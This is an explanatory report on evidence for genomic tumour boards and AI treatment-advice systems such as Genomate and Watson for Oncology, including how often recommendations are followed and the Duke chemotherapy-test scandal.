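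A third method imitates a randomised trial. When a patient's report arrives, researchers put a copy of the patient's record in each of the two groups. They drop a copy once the patient's treatment no longer fits that copy's group, and give extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients.

Van Putten and colleagues report none of these analyses. They counted survival from the date of the report and grouped patients by treatment that began later, so immortal time probably accounts for some of the 96 days. Excluding the 12 patients who died before their report arrived did not remove this bias, because others died after the report but before they could have started a drug.

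The bias may be even larger in *Molecular Tumor Boards in Malignant Melanoma*, which covers 80 patients at two German cancer centres. Patients who received the recommended treatment lived a median of 10.64 months, compared with 5.06 months for those who did not. But early death was one of the most common reasons for not receiving it, so some of the second group would probably have died early whatever the board recommended.

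### How often do patients get the recommended treatment?

*A nationwide comprehensive genomic profiling and molecular tumor board platform* (Volders, Aftimos and colleagues, 2025) reports on patients from 12 Belgian hospitals who had a 523-gene panel test. A national board recommended a treatment for 524 of them. Of the 454 whose later treatment the researchers could trace, 104 (23%) received the recommended treatment. Most recommendations were for clinical trials, which are often harder to arrange than an approved drug.

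Uptake of recommendations was higher in some smaller programmes. In *Molecular tumor board in advanced sarcoma*, 41 of 71 patients received the recommended treatment. The Zurich board described in *Precision Oncology Guided by Genomic Profiling in Breast Cancer* made recommendations for 63 patients, and 38 were treated accordingly. In *Real-world data on the clinical impact of molecular tumor boards*, only three of eight ovarian cancer patients received the recommended treatment.

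| Programme | Recommended or available treatment started |
|---|---|
| Belgium, advanced cancers | 104 of 454 (23%) |
| Amsterdam, reimbursed treatments | 63 of 159 (40%) |
| Amsterdam, experimental treatments | 71 of 373 (19%) |
| Sarcoma | 41 of 71 (58%) |
| Zurich, breast cancer | 38 of 63 (60%) |
| Two German centres, melanoma | 33.7% |
| Ovarian cancer | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Sending cases to a board doesn't guarantee that more patients will receive targeted treatment. In *Assessing the Impact of Comprehensive Genomic Profiling on Therapeutic Selection*, a Portuguese study of 205 patients, 22.9% of those whose cases went to a board received targeted treatment, compared with 24.8% of the others. The boards may have received harder cases, so these figures don't rule out an effect.

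Acting faster seems to help more patients get treatment before they die. *Precision oncology in advanced melanoma* reports that the share of patients at a Freiburg board who died without receiving a recommended treatment fell from 80.0% in 2021 to 38.1% in 2024. Over the same period, doctors referred patients earlier and the hospital sped up testing and requests for reimbursement. But part of the fall is due to shorter follow-up, because some of the 2024 patients were still alive and waiting.

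### How many of these were overrides?

Most of the recorded reasons for low uptake of a board's recommendations have little to do with doctors disagreeing. Of the 30 sarcoma patients who did not get the recommended treatment, 16 died before it could start and two were too ill. Reimbursement was pending or refused for four, and two preferred something else. Three were under observation and one continued an existing treatment, which might reflect a doctor's judgement. The reason was unknown for the other two.

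In the ovarian cancer study, the hospital's gynaecological tumour board agreed with all eight recommendations, but three patients deteriorated and two declined the treatment.

Of the 96 Amsterdam patients who did not start a reimbursed treatment, 34 had markers that added nothing to treatment they had already begun, 28 were in remission or still responding to earlier treatment, and five were too ill. Some of the 28 may get the recommended drug later, so a hospital that counted them as overrides would overstate how often clinicians disagreed with the recommendations.

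Belgium has the clearest evidence of doctors choosing a treatment other than the one recommended. Volders and colleagues list the treating doctor's choice as the reason a recommendation was not carried out in 27% of cases, the lack of a trial close enough to the patient in 21%, and rapid decline in 12%. If these are shares of the 350 recommendations that were not carried out, doctors chose another treatment in about 95 cases, or 21% of all 454 recommendations. This probably overstates how often they thought the match was wrong, because they often wanted to try another treatment first, and many of the board's matches had weak evidence and led only to early-stage trials.

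The same national board advised every Belgian hospital, but uptake of its recommendations differed greatly between hospitals, and one carried out none of them. The researchers don't know why. A hospital that judged an adviser by how often doctors overrode it could therefore be measuring local staffing or access to trials rather than the quality of the advice.

None of these figures measures how often clinicians override AI. ClinGeX users rejected or changed some of its conclusions during the month they used it, but those conclusions did not affect anyone's care.

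### How Genomate scores a tumour

Genomate, made by a company of the same name, is one of the few systems with published results from real patients. It scores drugs against all the alterations in a tumour at once, using a method called digital drug assignment. Petak, Kamal and colleagues (2021), in *A computational method for prioritizing targeted therapies in precision oncology*, describe a version with 12,620 if–then rules that experts had drawn from 7,306 publications. The software first scores each altered gene by how strongly the evidence suggests that it drives the cancer, then scores the proteins that drugs could target. In simplified form, it then calculates

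drug score = direct evidence for the drug − direct evidence against it + scores of linked genes and targets that favour it − scores of those that count against it

Clinical evidence and evidence from the same type of cancer carry more weight. One patient in the paper had breast cancer with a *PIK3CA* mutation and a loss of *PTEN*, much like the example patient. The software scored 287 drugs and other compounds for this patient, including these:

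| Drug | Score |
|---|---|
| Palbociclib | 4,604 |
| Letrozole, a hormone treatment | 3,898 |
| Everolimus, which the patient received | 2,887 |
| Alpelisib, which targets *PIK3CA* | 2,269 |
| Panitumumab | −1,488 |

An oncologist can look up the publications behind each score, which is impossible with many learned models. But this patient's results drew on 1,165 pieces of evidence, far too many to read before an appointment. Adding up evidence may also favour heavily studied drugs. Alpelisib, a *PIK3CA* drug, scored well above 1,000, the researchers' threshold for a high score, even though the tumour had a *KRAS* mutation, which ROME's board treated as a reason to reject such drugs.

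Petak and colleagues applied the software to 113 patients who had received matched drugs in SHIVA, the French trial that found no clear overall benefit from matching. They had built the software without using SHIVA's data.

| Score of the drug received | Patients | Cancer shrank or stayed stable | Median time without progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 12 | 17% | 1.95 months |
| 0 to 1,000 | 65 | 55% | 3.11 months |
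| Above 1,000 | 36 | 69% | 3.95 months |

The pattern is encouraging, but the lowest group had only 12 patients, and the difference between the upper two groups in how often treatment controlled the cancer could be due to chance. The hazard ratio for progression between the highest and lowest groups was 0.52, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 1.16. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, but without seeing the outcomes.

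Patients with high scores might simply have had slower-growing cancers. SHIVA's randomised control group could have helped to test this. If the score predicts who benefits from matched drugs, the advantage of those drugs over the doctor's choice of treatment should be larger in patients with high scores. But the published analysis covers only patients who took matched drugs. Petak and colleagues accept that they need randomised trials before the score can justify new treatments, and say that doctors should not use it to replace an approved drug with an unapproved one.

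### Results from Genomate's use

In Hungary, a board used drug rankings from the Genomate software to advise on children and young people with high-risk cancers. *Real-world performance analysis of a novel computational method* (Vodicska, Déri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software found a targeted drug for 72 of 100 patients. The board approved a targeted drug for 56 of them, and in 40 cases it was the drug the software had ranked first.

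The board agreed with the software's first choice in 40 of 72 cases and departed from it in 32 (44%). Some of these departures were not disagreements, because the board also considered earlier treatments, side effects and which drugs it could get. For most patients, the board saw the ranking before it decided, so automation bias may have contributed to some of the agreements. The researchers did not follow the patients' outcomes, so nobody knows whether the board's choices were better than the software's.

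Studies of lung cancer do include outcomes. *Real-world performance analysis of a universal computational reasoning model for precision oncology* (2025) looked back at 111 patients and found that those on drugs the model scored highly did better. On LinkedIn, Petak, who founded the company behind the model, put their five-year survival at 33%, compared with 6%. An earlier version of this work, ASCO's *Real-world performance of the digital drug-assignment system for precision oncology*, lists company employees among its authors.

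The benefit looks smaller in a larger analysis. In *Molecularly-informed prediction of treatment efficacy in the GENIE BPC NSCLC cohort*, Vodicska, Kispeter and colleagues (2026) scored the drugs that 1,078 American lung cancer patients had taken. Most of the authors work for Genomate.

| | Low score | Middle score | High score | Chemotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time without progression | 1.7 months | 3.9 months | 5.1 months | 4.2 months |
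| Median survival | 9.0 months | 16.2 months | 23.3 months | 23.5 months |
| Alive at 12 months | 36% | 53% | 63% | 65% |

Among targeted drugs and immunotherapies, the score separated better treatments from worse ones, but patients on the high-scoring drugs lived no longer than those on chemotherapy. The groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the drugs were no better than chemotherapy. Some low scores may reflect obvious mismatches, such as an *EGFR* drug for a patient without an *EGFR* mutation, which an oncologist could spot without software.

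In June 2026 Genomate Health began selling second opinions directly to American patients. Everything known about the service comes from the company's press release (Genomate Health, 2026). Patients upload their medical records and the results of a test covering at least 50 genes. Genetic counsellors and oncologists review the software's findings, and an oncologist then discusses them with the patient by video. The patient also gets a written report with the recommended options, the reasoning behind them, any uncertainties and links to the literature.

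These reports would give the patient's own oncologist something to check. In the release, the company doesn't report how often its reviewers overrule the software, or any outcomes for people who have used the service. It claims that only around 7% of cancer patients benefit from precision oncology today, but offers no evidence that a second opinion raises that figure.

### Drug combinations designed for one patient

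Most tumours have several alterations, so a single drug may not target all of them. In a study called I-PREDICT, doctors at the University of California San Diego tried to target more of them by designing a treatment for each patient. Clinicians, not AI, chose the drugs. Narang (2026), in *Further Promise and Potential for Precision Medicine in Oncology*, reports that 210 patients received 157 different treatments, 103 of which were combinations with no established dose.

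The researchers gave each treatment a matching score:

matching score = alterations targeted / all alterations found in the tumour

The score is the percentage of a tumour's alterations that the drugs target, so it is 75% if they target three out of four. Patients with higher scores went longer without progression and lived longer. Severe drug-related side effects affected 6.5% of patients on the new combinations and 15.5% of those on established treatments. Doctors had started the new combinations at low doses, which probably helped limit side effects.

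I-PREDICT did not randomise patients, and the score depends on the tumour as well as the treatment. One drug can give a score of 100% in a tumour with a single alteration but only 20% in a tumour with five. If tumours with fewer alterations also grow more slowly, patients with high scores would tend to live longer even if the extra drugs did nothing.

The study used 157 treatments for 210 patients, so it can't show which combinations work. A randomised trial could still test the method of designing the combinations, as with the melanoma vaccine, and the San Diego team is planning one.

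### What hospitals would need to record

Hospitals could learn from cases where doctors override a recommendation, but few keep the records needed to do so. The Zurich researchers could not say why doctors had not followed their board's advice, because doctors there don't routinely record their reasons. In Belgium, local teams gave the reasons at the end of the study, when they may already have known how the patient had done.

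*When actionable genomic findings do not translate into treatment in precision oncology* proposes that boards answer several questions with each recommendation, including whether the treatment is for now or later, how strong the evidence is, whether the patient can get the drug or reach the trial, and what the next best option is. Answering these in advance would make it easier to tell whether a recommendation was overridden or the treatment was never available.

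An AI system needs some further details. If the example patient's oncologist rejected a *PIK3CA* drug, the record might look like this:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the system recommended | *PIK3CA* drug, ranked first |
| Software version and date of its drug database | Version number; November 2023 |
| What the system knew | Both mutations, but not her diabetes |
| Her condition when the report arrived | Fitness, blood sugar, earlier treatments |
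| The oncologist's decision and its date | Override |
| Main reason, chosen from a fixed list | Risk of side effects |
| Treatment given and its start date | Chemotherapy |
| Outcome | Dates of progression and death; side effects |

The dates would let researchers account for immortal time bias, and the information on the patient's condition would help them adjust for confounding. The list of reasons should distinguish cases where the doctor thought the treatment was wrong for the patient from those where the doctor postponed it, the patient declined it or the drug was unavailable. Hospitals need to keep the same records when doctors follow a recommendation, so that researchers can compare those cases with the overrides.

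Records of overrides and the reasons for them would quickly reveal some faults. If oncologists kept overriding the system because it did not account for diabetes, the developer could add that information. Finding out whether overrides help patients would take much longer. A hospital that received 500 AI recommendations a year and overrode 10% of them would need eight years to record 400 overrides, roughly the number of disagreements needed in a randomised comparison. By then the software and the drugs would have changed. Hospitals would have to pool their records, which works only if they all use the same list of reasons.

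## Failures of genomic and AI treatment advice, and who found them

Few hospitals keep records that would reveal bad treatment advice, so the best-known failures came to light in other ways. Statisticians at another cancer centre exposed errors in Duke University's chemotherapy tests by rebuilding the results from public data. Doctors complained about IBM's Watson for Oncology after trying it on their own patients.

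### Duke University's chemotherapy tests

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene activity could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They began with a public collection of about 60 cancer cell lines and data on how each responded to common drugs. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes. They applied the models to patients' tumours and reported good predictions for several drugs.

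Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there to look into it. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) describe how they worked backwards from the published results to find out what the Duke group had done.

Simple counts revealed some of the errors. For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke group tested their model on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, 23 labelled sensitive and 99 resistant. The source data sets they cited contained 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once labelled sensitive and three times resistant. The cell lines labelled sensitive to doxorubicin included one named for its resistance to the drug. A model trained on reversed labels would tend to recommend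 a drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

The errors for cisplatin were harder to find. The Duke group had published a list of 45 genes without naming the cell lines used to produce it. Baggerly and Coombes looked up the genes in the public data and found that their activity did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones, but the activity of the genes one row below them did. The statisticians then guessed which cell lines the group had used, ran the group's software, and changed the guess one cell line at a time to bring the result closer to the published list. With the one-row shift accounted for, these changes raised the number of matching genes from 30 to 36 and then 41.

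This invented example shows how such a shift can go unnoticed. Each gene has the values of the gene below it, and gene D has those of a fifth gene.

| Gene | Sensitive cells, correct | Resistant cells, correct | Sensitive cells, shifted | Resistant cells, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The software would choose genes B and D from the correct table, but it chooses A and C from the shifted one. The output looks just as good because the numbers are real measurements and still separate the cells perfectly.

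If the patients' data have the same shift, the predictions may still be right, since the software always reads B's values under A's name. The Duke group maintained that nearly all the errors in their lists were clerical and did not affect the tests. But if another hospital uses the list with correctly labelled data, every patient gets the same useless answer. In every tumour, gene A is 5, slightly closer to the resistant value, and gene C is 4, slightly closer to the sensitive one.

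Baggerly and Coombes could not match the other four entries on the cisplatin list (*ERCC1* twice, *ERCC4* and *FANCM*). Two of these entries could not have come from the data, because the laboratory had not measured them. All three genes help repair DNA, and the Duke group had pointed to such genes as a sign that the test made biological sense. A doctor who compared the list with textbook biology would therefore have been reassured by genes that did not belong on it.

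The problems went beyond clerical errors. The group also had a test for response to cyclophosphamide, a drug that has no effect on cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form. The cell lines therefore could not have shown which patients would respond. The published AUC for this test in one group of breast cancer patients was 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, which is worse than guessing. When they applied the general method without the errors they had found, its predictions were no better than chance.

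### What a student saw from inside the laboratory

Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, had found other faults by early 2008. His memo, published years later as *The Med Student's Memo* (Perez, 2015), describes how the laboratory developed a test for sensitivity to radiation. The laboratory started with 59 cell lines and dropped more than half because they did not fit the model, so the remaining lines fitted it well.

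Perez also objected to choosing genes from all the samples before cross-validation, in which researchers build a model on some samples and test it on the rest. Suppose researchers randomly label five of ten cell lines sensitive and the other five resistant. The chance that an unrelated gene's activity separates the two groups perfectly is 2 / 252, or about 0.8%, so about 95 of 12,000 such genes would do so by luck. Holding back one cell line afterwards doesn't properly test the model, because researchers have already used that cell line to choose the genes. Perez reported that this method could reach more than 90% accuracy on random samples.

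The laboratory's papers did not clearly report the discarded cell lines, so an outsider would have struggled to learn about them. Potti and Nevins promised to review the data. According to The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab* (2015), Duke officials persuaded Perez to treat the matter as a difference of opinion with two senior scientists.

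### How long it took to stop the trials

By then, doctors at Duke were using the tests to choose treatment in three clinical trials, one in breast cancer and two in lung cancer. The trials enrolled 56, 47 and 24 patients, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). The *Duke Scandal Timeline* records that Baggerly and Coombes learned of the trials only in 2009.

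Duke suspended the trials that October, after their paper appeared and the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) raised concerns. The university asked two outside statisticians for a review. They judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to repeat the work. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke evidence that all the samples in a newly posted validation set had the wrong labels. Duke's leaders did not give this evidence to the reviewers because they feared it would bias them. The trials restarted in February 2010.

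NCI was partly funding one of the trials, so it asked for the data and code behind the cisplatin test. Its staff could not reproduce the results and requested the original records. Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010, a week after The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. A Duke statistician found the original measurements for one set of cell lines, and they differed from those NCI had received. The test's predictions were associated with the altered measurements but not with the original ones. Duke closed two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011.

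The federal Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had committed research misconduct. Its *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) says that he reversed the recorded responses of 24 of 133 patients to make a test appear more accurate, among other changes. Potti neither admitted nor denied the misconduct finding. Journals retracted nine papers named in it.

A simple count would not have revealed those 24 reversals because, according to the Institute of Medicine, 12 went in each direction, leaving the totals at 34 responders and 99 non-responders. Finding them took a patient-by-patient comparison with MD Anderson's records. Published data and code can expose many errors, but they may not reveal that someone altered the data before publication, because the altered data and the code can still be consistent with each other.

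The doctors treating patients in the trials had little chance of noticing a problem. Every recommendation was for a standard drug, so none looked strange on its own. If wrong advice lowered the response rate from 40% to 30%, a doctor with ten patients would expect three responses instead of four. Patients later sued Duke, claiming harm, but with a difference that small, it would be hard to tell from one patient's outcome whether the advice was to blame. Potti's co-authors were closer to the work, but none of the 162 whom Duke eventually contacted had asked for a retraction before then.

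The Institute of Medicine recommended that developers confirm a test on samples they did not use to build it, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes. It also recommended that they release the data and code, fix every step of the calculation before a trial begins, and consult the FDA early. Releasing the data and code would help outsiders find shifted rows. Hiding the outcomes from developers would protect against altered outcomes, if someone else holds the records. Duke's ethics board had thought the FDA did not consider computer models to be devices. The Institute of Medicine thinks FDA review would probably have uncovered some of the problems before any patient was treated.

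### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, although IBM sold it as a system that drew on vast amounts of medical data. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a republished investigation by the news site STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. The doctors chose which treatments Watson would label as recommended, alternative or not recommended, even for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy and for whom there was little evidence. Watson learned these doctors' preferences without any data on whether the treatments had worked for patients.

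Watson also searched the literature for studies to support its recommendations, but it did not base the recommendations on those studies. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had reached them. He needed only the study and his patient's record to see the mismatch.

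Other hospitals tested Watson on their own cases. In Denmark, oncologists agreed with it in about 33% of cases, and their hospital decided not to use it. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. The Danish hospital could conclude from the low agreement that the advice did not suit its practice, though not that Watson was wrong in the other 67% of cases.

Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers in India with a tumour board's earlier decisions, then asked the board to reconsider the cases where they differed. Agreement rose from 73% to 93% because the board revised its decisions, partly to take account of newer treatments. Healthcare Weekly reported IBM's mistaken claim that Watson's accuracy had risen by this amount. The study also counted a match if Watson had listed the board's choice only as an alternative.

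The most serious allegations come from internal IBM slides that STAT obtained in 2018. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises STAT's report. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a prominent warning against its use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed such examples came from system tests and did not involve real patients. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed and that IBM disputed the allegations.

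According to the documents, one or two doctors had trained the system using invented cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering confirmed that the cases were synthetic and argued that old patient records reflect out-of-date treatment. That argument is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but because the patients were invented, nobody could use the training cases to find out whether the recommended treatments worked.

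Almost any oncologist would catch the mistake in the recommendation for the bleeding man. But a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists was following Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients may well have received better care than before, because generalists had been treating them, but generalists are also less able than oncologists to notice when the advice is wrong.

IBM's other cancer product, Watson for Genomics, matched tumour alterations to drugs and trials. *Watson Brings the Promise of Precision Medicine to the Fight Against Cancer* (DiSanzo, 2016) announced its commercial launch with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing* (Patel, Michelini and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the software on 1,018 patients whose cases a board in North Carolina had already reviewed.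 In 323 of them, the software found potentially useful alterations that the board had not identified. Most of these alterations could qualify a patient for a clinical trial, and for nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the relevant trial had only just opened. Some of the researchers worked for IBM, and the study did not show that the extra findings improved anyone's health.

Neither product lasted. The Register (2019) reported that IBM's health division laid off many of its employees in 2018 after failing to win hospital contracts. In 2022, IBM sold most of the business to focus on cloud computing and other AI, according to Medtech Insight's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*.

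### Harmless variants that looked dangerous

A recommendation can also be wrong because a laboratory has misclassified a genetic variant. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a thickening of the heart muscle that affects roughly one person in 500 and can cause sudden death. Doctors use genetic tests to find its cause and to decide which relatives need regular heart checks.

Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, searched public sequencing data for variants that earlier studies had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Some were far too common to cause the disease, and these were much more common in Black Americans than in white Americans. The researchers then searched a leading testing laboratory's records and found several patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, whose reports had wrongly classed such variants as harmful.

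The earlier studies had compared patients with too few healthy Black people. Suppose 2% of Black Americans carry a harmless variant that is absent in white people. A study with 100 white controls would never find it in a healthy person, so it might seem to cause the disease. With 100 Black controls, the chance of finding at least one carrier is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

The mistake can also affect the patient's relatives. If a brother does not carry the harmless variant, his doctor may tell him that he has not inherited the disease and stop checking his heart, even though he may have inherited the real cause, which is still unknown.

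The treating doctors could not reasonably have spotted the mistake when the laboratory issued the reports, because the published studies seemed to support it. Doctors today can look up how common a variant is in people of different ancestries, if databases include enough of them. An AI system that relies on an old classification will repeat the error even if the rest of its analysis is sound.

### Which checks would have caught the errors?

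The table lists each fault with the most useful of the four checks on a recommendation. The input data here include the data used to build the system.

| Fault | Most useful check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Duke: shifted genes and reversed labels | Input data | A statistician with the public data and the software |
| Duke: altered patient responses | Input data | Someone with the original hospital records |
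| Duke: a method that did not work | Record of results | A team testing it on new patients whose outcomes the developers could not see |
| Watson: study of the wrong patients | Cited evidence | The treating doctor |
| Watson: drug for a bleeding patient | Reasoning for this patient | The treating doctor |
| Watson: one hospital's preferences | Record of results | Another hospital, using its own cases |
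| Harmless heart variants | Cited evidence | A geneticist with data from diverse populations |

Treating doctors could catch the faults that involved a mismatch with a patient they knew. They could not be expected to find the others, which required data on many people. In the Duke case, the Institute of Medicine estimates that a proper review of the tests would also have taken four to six weeks of intensive work. A hospital could not do such a review for each recommendation, but it could reasonably expect someone to do one for each system before doctors start using it.

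Language models can make a similar mistake. In Augsburg, ChatGPT cited a paper about resistance to cetuximab as support for using the drug. Anyone who looked up the paper could see that reversal, whereas Duke's reversed labels were in files that few doctors would open.

### What the known failures can't tell us

These three cases do not show how often genomic or AI advice is wrong, because nobody knows how many other failures have gone unnoticed.

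Openness also affects which failures are found. Baggerly and Coombes could examine the Duke tests because the cell-line data were public and the Duke group had posted its software. A survey they cite found that 10 of 18 gene-activity papers in a leading journal could not be reproduced even in principle. Any errors in those 10 papers would be harder to find, though the survey doesn't show that there are any. A company that publishes nothing may therefore have fewer known failures than one that invites scrutiny.

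Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) reports that Watson had helped in the care of more than 84,000 patients. The slides mentioned "multiple examples" of unsafe or incorrect advice. We can't calculate an error rate from these reports, because nobody had checked the advice for all of those patients, and the examples may have come from tests.

To estimate how often a system is wrong, a hospital would have to check a random sample of its recommendations, including those no doctor had questioned. If independent experts reviewed 300 and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below about 3 / 300, or 1%. A system used for 84,000 people could still make up to 840 serious errors at that rate.
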